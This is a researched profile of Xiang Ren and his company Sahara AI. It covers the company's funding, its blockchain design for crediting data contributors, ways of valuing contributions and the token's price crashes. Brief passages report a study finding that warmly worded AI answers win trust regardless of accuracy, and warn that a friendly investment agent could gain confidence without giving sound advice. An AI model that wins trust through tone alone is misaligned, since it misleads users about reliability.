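In the third year of his doctorate, probably 2015 or 2016, Ren and two fellow students founded his first company, Style Puzzle, which used deep learning to recommend clothes. They wanted people to make a digital record of their wardrobes so that the program could suggest combinations to suit their tastes. The venture lasted a year and a half. Ren, who is the source for all of these details, told The Tech Optimist that it taught him how much a start-up depends on marketing and managing people, however good the product.

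In his third year at USC, around 2020, Ren began consulting part-time for Snapchat. He helped its data team predict how people would engage with the app and build models that adapt to individual users. He said the work taught him to weigh a method's complexity against the need to run it for very many people. Snapchat had funded research at the INK Lab in June 2019, so the consultancy may have grown out of that funding. It had ended by March 2024, when he was listed as a former adviser in his USC biography, according to CoinDesk's *USC Professor's Crypto Startup 'Sahara' Raises $6M to Reward AI Trainers*.

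### The Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute. Ren gave a talk there on commonsense reasoning in February 2022 and began part-time work as a visiting research scientist that April, according to the USC INK Lab. He worked on machine common sense, which his own lab was already studying.

Ren also worked with AI2 researchers to study how an AI's wording affects people's trust in its answers. He described the study in Sahara AI's *AMA* (2025), a recorded public discussion, and from his description it appears to be *Rel-A.I.*, led by Kaitlyn Zhou of Stanford. He said that people trust an answer more readily when the AI words it warmly, whether or not it is correct.

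IQ.wiki dates the end of Ren's AI2 post to March 2024. CoinDesk reported that month that his USC biography still listed him as spending time at AI2. This makes a much earlier departure less likely, but university biographies are often out of date, and his gave an outdated rank. The March date is at least plausible, since Sahara AI announced its first funding round that month.

### Founding and funding Sahara AI

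Ren and Tyler Zhou founded Sahara AI in 2023. Zhou had been an investment director at Binance Labs, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's investment arm, which later put money into the company. Ren traces the idea to conversations with Zhou in 2022, when he thought AI was becoming more than a toy. Models could by then translate, summarise and answer scientific questions better than the average person, so he began to worry about who would own them and whose jobs they would take.

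The cryptocurrency investor Polychain Capital led Sahara AI's $6 million seed round in March 2024. Samsung Next, Matrix Partners and the car-parts maker Motherson Group joined the round. The company raised another $37 million that August. The Block's *Crypto-AI startup Sahara Labs raises $37 million in strategic funding* (2024) lists Pantera Capital and Polychain as joint leaders and Binance Labs as a participant. ETCentric's *AI Startup Co-Founded by USC Professor Raises New Funding* (2024) lists all three as leaders, and Ren also named Binance Labs as a leader when he spoke to The Tech Optimist shortly before the announcement. He declined to tell The Block how the round was structured or what the company was worth. The company had more than 60 staff by then.

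### Ren's case for ownership

Ren says that people use ChatGPT for free and in return give it information and sometimes their own thoughts. He told Ballon that many don't realise they are strengthening AI with their knowledge. If AI becomes good enough to replace them at work, they own no part of what they helped to build. He expects AI to take over some customer service and sales jobs. He proposes giving people ownership of the data they contribute, so that they earn something when that data improves AI.

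He thinks AI would benefit too. He argues that people who fear losing control of their photos, messages and emails will keep them private, and that an AI with little information about its users can't do much for them. With better protection, more people might let it learn from their personal data.

Ren doubts that the big AI companies have any incentive to pay their users. He told CoinDesk that the solution "has to come from the bottom, with some disruptive technology". Experts could charge for access to AI agents trained on their professional knowledge, and other people could contribute to more general models. Both groups would receive "a share of the model" and part of any profit.

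Users already get a service that is expensive to run in exchange for their data. Ren acknowledges this but considers it a poor exchange if they may lose their jobs as a result. A harder problem for his plan is that Sahara AI can pay only people who contribute through its own system, and cannot make OpenAI or Google share the income from models they have already trained.

The payments might also be too small to make up for lost work. In a hypothetical case where a model earned $1 billion a year and its owner shared a tenth of that equally among 100 million contributors, each person would get only $1 a year.

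Contributors with expert knowledge are likely to earn more. Vishal Gupta, a data scientist at USC, said in the Los Angeles Business Journal article *Sahara Labs Raises $37 Million in Funding Round* that companies have often trained language models with unskilled, low-paid labour, but that this will probably not work for specialised tasks. For example, a company that needs data on whether a tax filing is fraudulent has to pay a tax expert to examine it. This supports Ren's view that contributors' knowledge is valuable. But a company can pay the expert a fee without using a blockchain or offering a share in the model.

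### How the payments would work

Sahara AI's design begins with provenance, a record of where a dataset or model came from and who contributed to it. Someone who uploads a dataset registers it on the company's blockchain, which records its owner and controls who may use it. If a developer trains a model on the dataset, the blockchain links the two, and it adds links for improved versions of the model and applications built on it. When an application earns money, the system can follow these links back to the contributors.

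The next step is to adapt a general model to a particular user's data. Ren plans to do this with a version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to retrain a model cheaply. Part of a language model is a large table of numbers, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

*W* + *B* × *A*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, the user trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. In Sahara AI's "decentralised" version, users start from a freely available model such as Llama 3 or Mistral and adapt it without sending their data to anyone else. Their data could still leak if they later sell access to the adapted model, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

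Finally, people can offer datasets, models and agents on a marketplace. Buyers can pay each time they use one, pay once for full access or buy a licence for a fixed period, according to CoinDesk's *Sahara AI*, a page about the company's token.

Suppose a nurse called Ana writes 500 of the 10,000 entries in a dataset of medical questions. A developer adapts a model to it and agrees to give the dataset's contributors 20 per cent of the revenue. If customers pay $1,000 in a month, the contributors share $200. Ana wrote 5 per cent of the entries, so she gets $10. The numbers are invented, and so is the rule that divides the money by counting entries.

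Counting entries is easy, but Ana earns the same whether hers gave the model new information about a rare disease or repeated information it already had. One way to measure her effect is to retrain the model without her entries and see how much worse it performs. For thousands of contributors, that would take thousands of training runs. The result can also be wrong. If Ana and a colleague submit the same useful facts, removing either person's entries changes nothing, so both contributions are valued at zero, even though removing both would make the model worse.

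A fairer measure, the Shapley value, averages a person's effect over every possible group of other contributors. But 30 contributors can form more than a billion groups, so in practice researchers have to estimate the value.

Asked about misinformation in Sahara AI's 2025 discussion, Ren said the company was trying to put a watermark on every step from the dataset to the model's output, so that people could trace who was responsible for it. He described linking a model's behaviour to particular training data as active research that the company was following closely. A watermark might show that a developer used Ana's data, but not how much the data helped.

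The blockchain has a similar limit. It can preserve a claim of ownership, but it can't show whether Ana copied her entries from a textbook. A record linking a model to a dataset also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it. The company's 2026 plans address the second problem with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs that a program ran as described, according to Bloomingbit's *Sahara AI unveils 2026 expansion roadmap* (2026).

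### What was running by late 2026

By late 2026, people could do paid data work for Sahara AI and trade its token, but the company's own blockchain was apparently still a test version. The table combines the September 2025 roadmap from Sahara AI (2025) with Bloomingbit's March 2026 report and a headline on Invezz's *Sahara AI (SAHARA)* about the Sorin agent.

| Part of the system | Latest known state |
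|---|---|
| Platform for collecting and labelling data | Open to everyone since the third quarter of 2025, with rewards that contributors can withdraw |
| Marketplace and tool for building agents | Public trial since the third quarter of 2025; expansion planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Sorin, an investment agent | Launched |
| Token | On sale since June 2025, using the existing Ethereum and BNB blockchains |
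| The company's own blockchain | Public test version since May 2025; full launch planned for the end of 2026 |
| Use of the token to run and govern that blockchain | Planned to follow the full launch |

The full launch of Sahara AI's blockchain is late. InfStones, which helped run the test version, gave a target of the third quarter of 2025 in its *Project research report Sahara AI modular AI collaboration platform empowering decentralized intelligence*. In March 2026, BitcoinWorld's *SaharaAI Agentic AppChain Mainnet Launch* reported a new target of the fourth quarter of that year. On 19 November 2026, CoinDesk's page still described the blockchain as a test version, although that text is undated and may be old.

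Own Your Mind, an anonymous ratings site, called Sahara AI a "well-funded centralised AI platform with blockchain aspirations" before the token's June 2026 fall. The site has little authority, but its description fits the company's own roadmaps. People can already earn money from data work, but the independent ledger meant to protect their ownership is unfinished.

It is hard to tell how many people use the system. In a May 2025 press release, Sahara AI (2025) reported more than 3.2 million accounts on an earlier, private test version. Accounts on test blockchains usually cost nothing, and people often open several in the hope of free tokens. Yellow (2026) found few independent figures on the blockchain's use. According to Own Your Mind, the data platform has more than 200,000 users and 2.55 million approved entries, or about 13 per user, but those numbers probably come from the company.

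Sahara AI also had about three dozen corporate customers in August 2024, including Microsoft, Amazon and Snapchat's parent company, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ETCentric. Ren told The Block about two projects. One was for a Hollywood agency whose online creators wanted "personal replicas" to talk to their fans. The other gave Motherson's clients AI assistants for designers, HR staff and marketing teams. Motherson invested in Sahara AI's seed round and its vice-chairman advises the company, so it is not an independent judge of the product.

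Sorin is close to something Ren hoped for in the 2025 discussion. He wanted people to be able to give an agent a sum of money and some vague wishes, and to treat it "as your companion, as an advisor, as a friend". He said agents still gave inconsistent results on long, loosely defined tasks, such as finding someone a house. His research on trust is a reason for caution, because a friendly investment agent could win people's confidence without giving good advice. Ren called for basic government rules on tracing the source of AI-generated content, and said safety was at least as important as new capabilities.

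### The token and its falls in price

The company's token, SAHARA, is a tradable digital unit recorded on a blockchain. People can use it to pay for datasets and models, and the company uses it to reward contributors. Ren declined to comment when The Block asked in August 2024 about plans for a token. *사하라에이아이(SAHARA)* (2025), a document from the South Korean exchange Coinone, dates the first tokens to 16 June 2025 and lists the issuers as the Sahara Foundation and Sahara AI Ltd., a Cayman Islands company. The price peaked at $0.1631 on 24 July 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *Sahara AI price*.

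On 29 November 2025, the price fell by more than half within minutes, from that day's high of $0.081 to a low of $0.0346. Collymore (2025), in *How the Sahara AI team is dealing with the price crash*, reported that most of the blame fell on an unnamed market maker, a firm that keeps trading going by constantly offering to buy and sell. An exchange had reportedly noticed unusual trading by the firm and closed the firm's positions, which pushed the price down further.

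Ren denied that there had been a security breach or that insiders had sold tokens. He pointed out that the team and early investors could not sell theirs until June 2026. Three days later the company blamed futures trading, according to a post quoted in *Latest Sahara AI (SAHARA) News Update*. Futures let traders bet on a price with borrowed money. If a trader bets on a rise and the price falls too far, the exchange automatically sells the trader's position, which can lower the price further and trigger more forced sales. The company's explanation is compatible with the story about the market maker.

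The price collapsed again on 9 June 2026, by 55 to 65 per cent depending on the report. It reached a record low of $0.0129, according to BeInCrypto's *SAHARA Token Crashes 56% as Sahara AI Investigates Internal Selloff*. Traders noticed that 600 million tokens linked to the project had moved that day, and some accused the company of selling them. The company replied that the transfer was a scheduled deposit in a new "bridge", which lets people move tokens between blockchains. AMBCrypto's *Sahara AI denies triggering 60% price crash* (2026) quoted it as saying that "No team tokens have been sold". COINTURK NEWS noted that the company's assurance about security was identical to the one it had given in November.

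The company opened an internal investigation and within two days again blamed forced futures sales, according to CoinMarketCap's *Latest Sahara AI (SAHARA) News Update* (2026), an automated summary. The accusation rests mainly on the timing of the transfer. But the company's denial is hard to check, since exchanges keep their own records of trades and a public blockchain doesn't show who sold on an exchange. Traders also had an innocent reason to sell, because about 1.03 billion more tokens, a tenth of the total supply, were due to become available for sale on 26 June.

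Later that month the company postponed the release of investors' tokens by three months and those of the founders, team and advisers by six. It also promised to use revenue to buy tokens back, according to AskFuzz's *Sahara AI surges 21 amid token unlock concerns*. AskFuzz also described the June release as going ahead anyway, but later counts suggest that most of it was delayed. CoinMarketCap listed 3.57 billion tokens in circulation in August, not much more than the 3.4 billion Invezz had listed earlier. CoinDesk's figure was 4.36 billion by 19 November, which fits with investors' tokens entering circulation in late September.

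The measures did not stop the decline. At the end of November 2026 the token traded at $0.00433, according to the security company CertiK, about 97 per cent below its peak. Large holders had 92 per cent of the tokens that CertiK tracked, though such figures can include exchanges that hold tokens for many customers. If the company keeps to its new schedule, the founders and team can sell their tokens from late December 2026.
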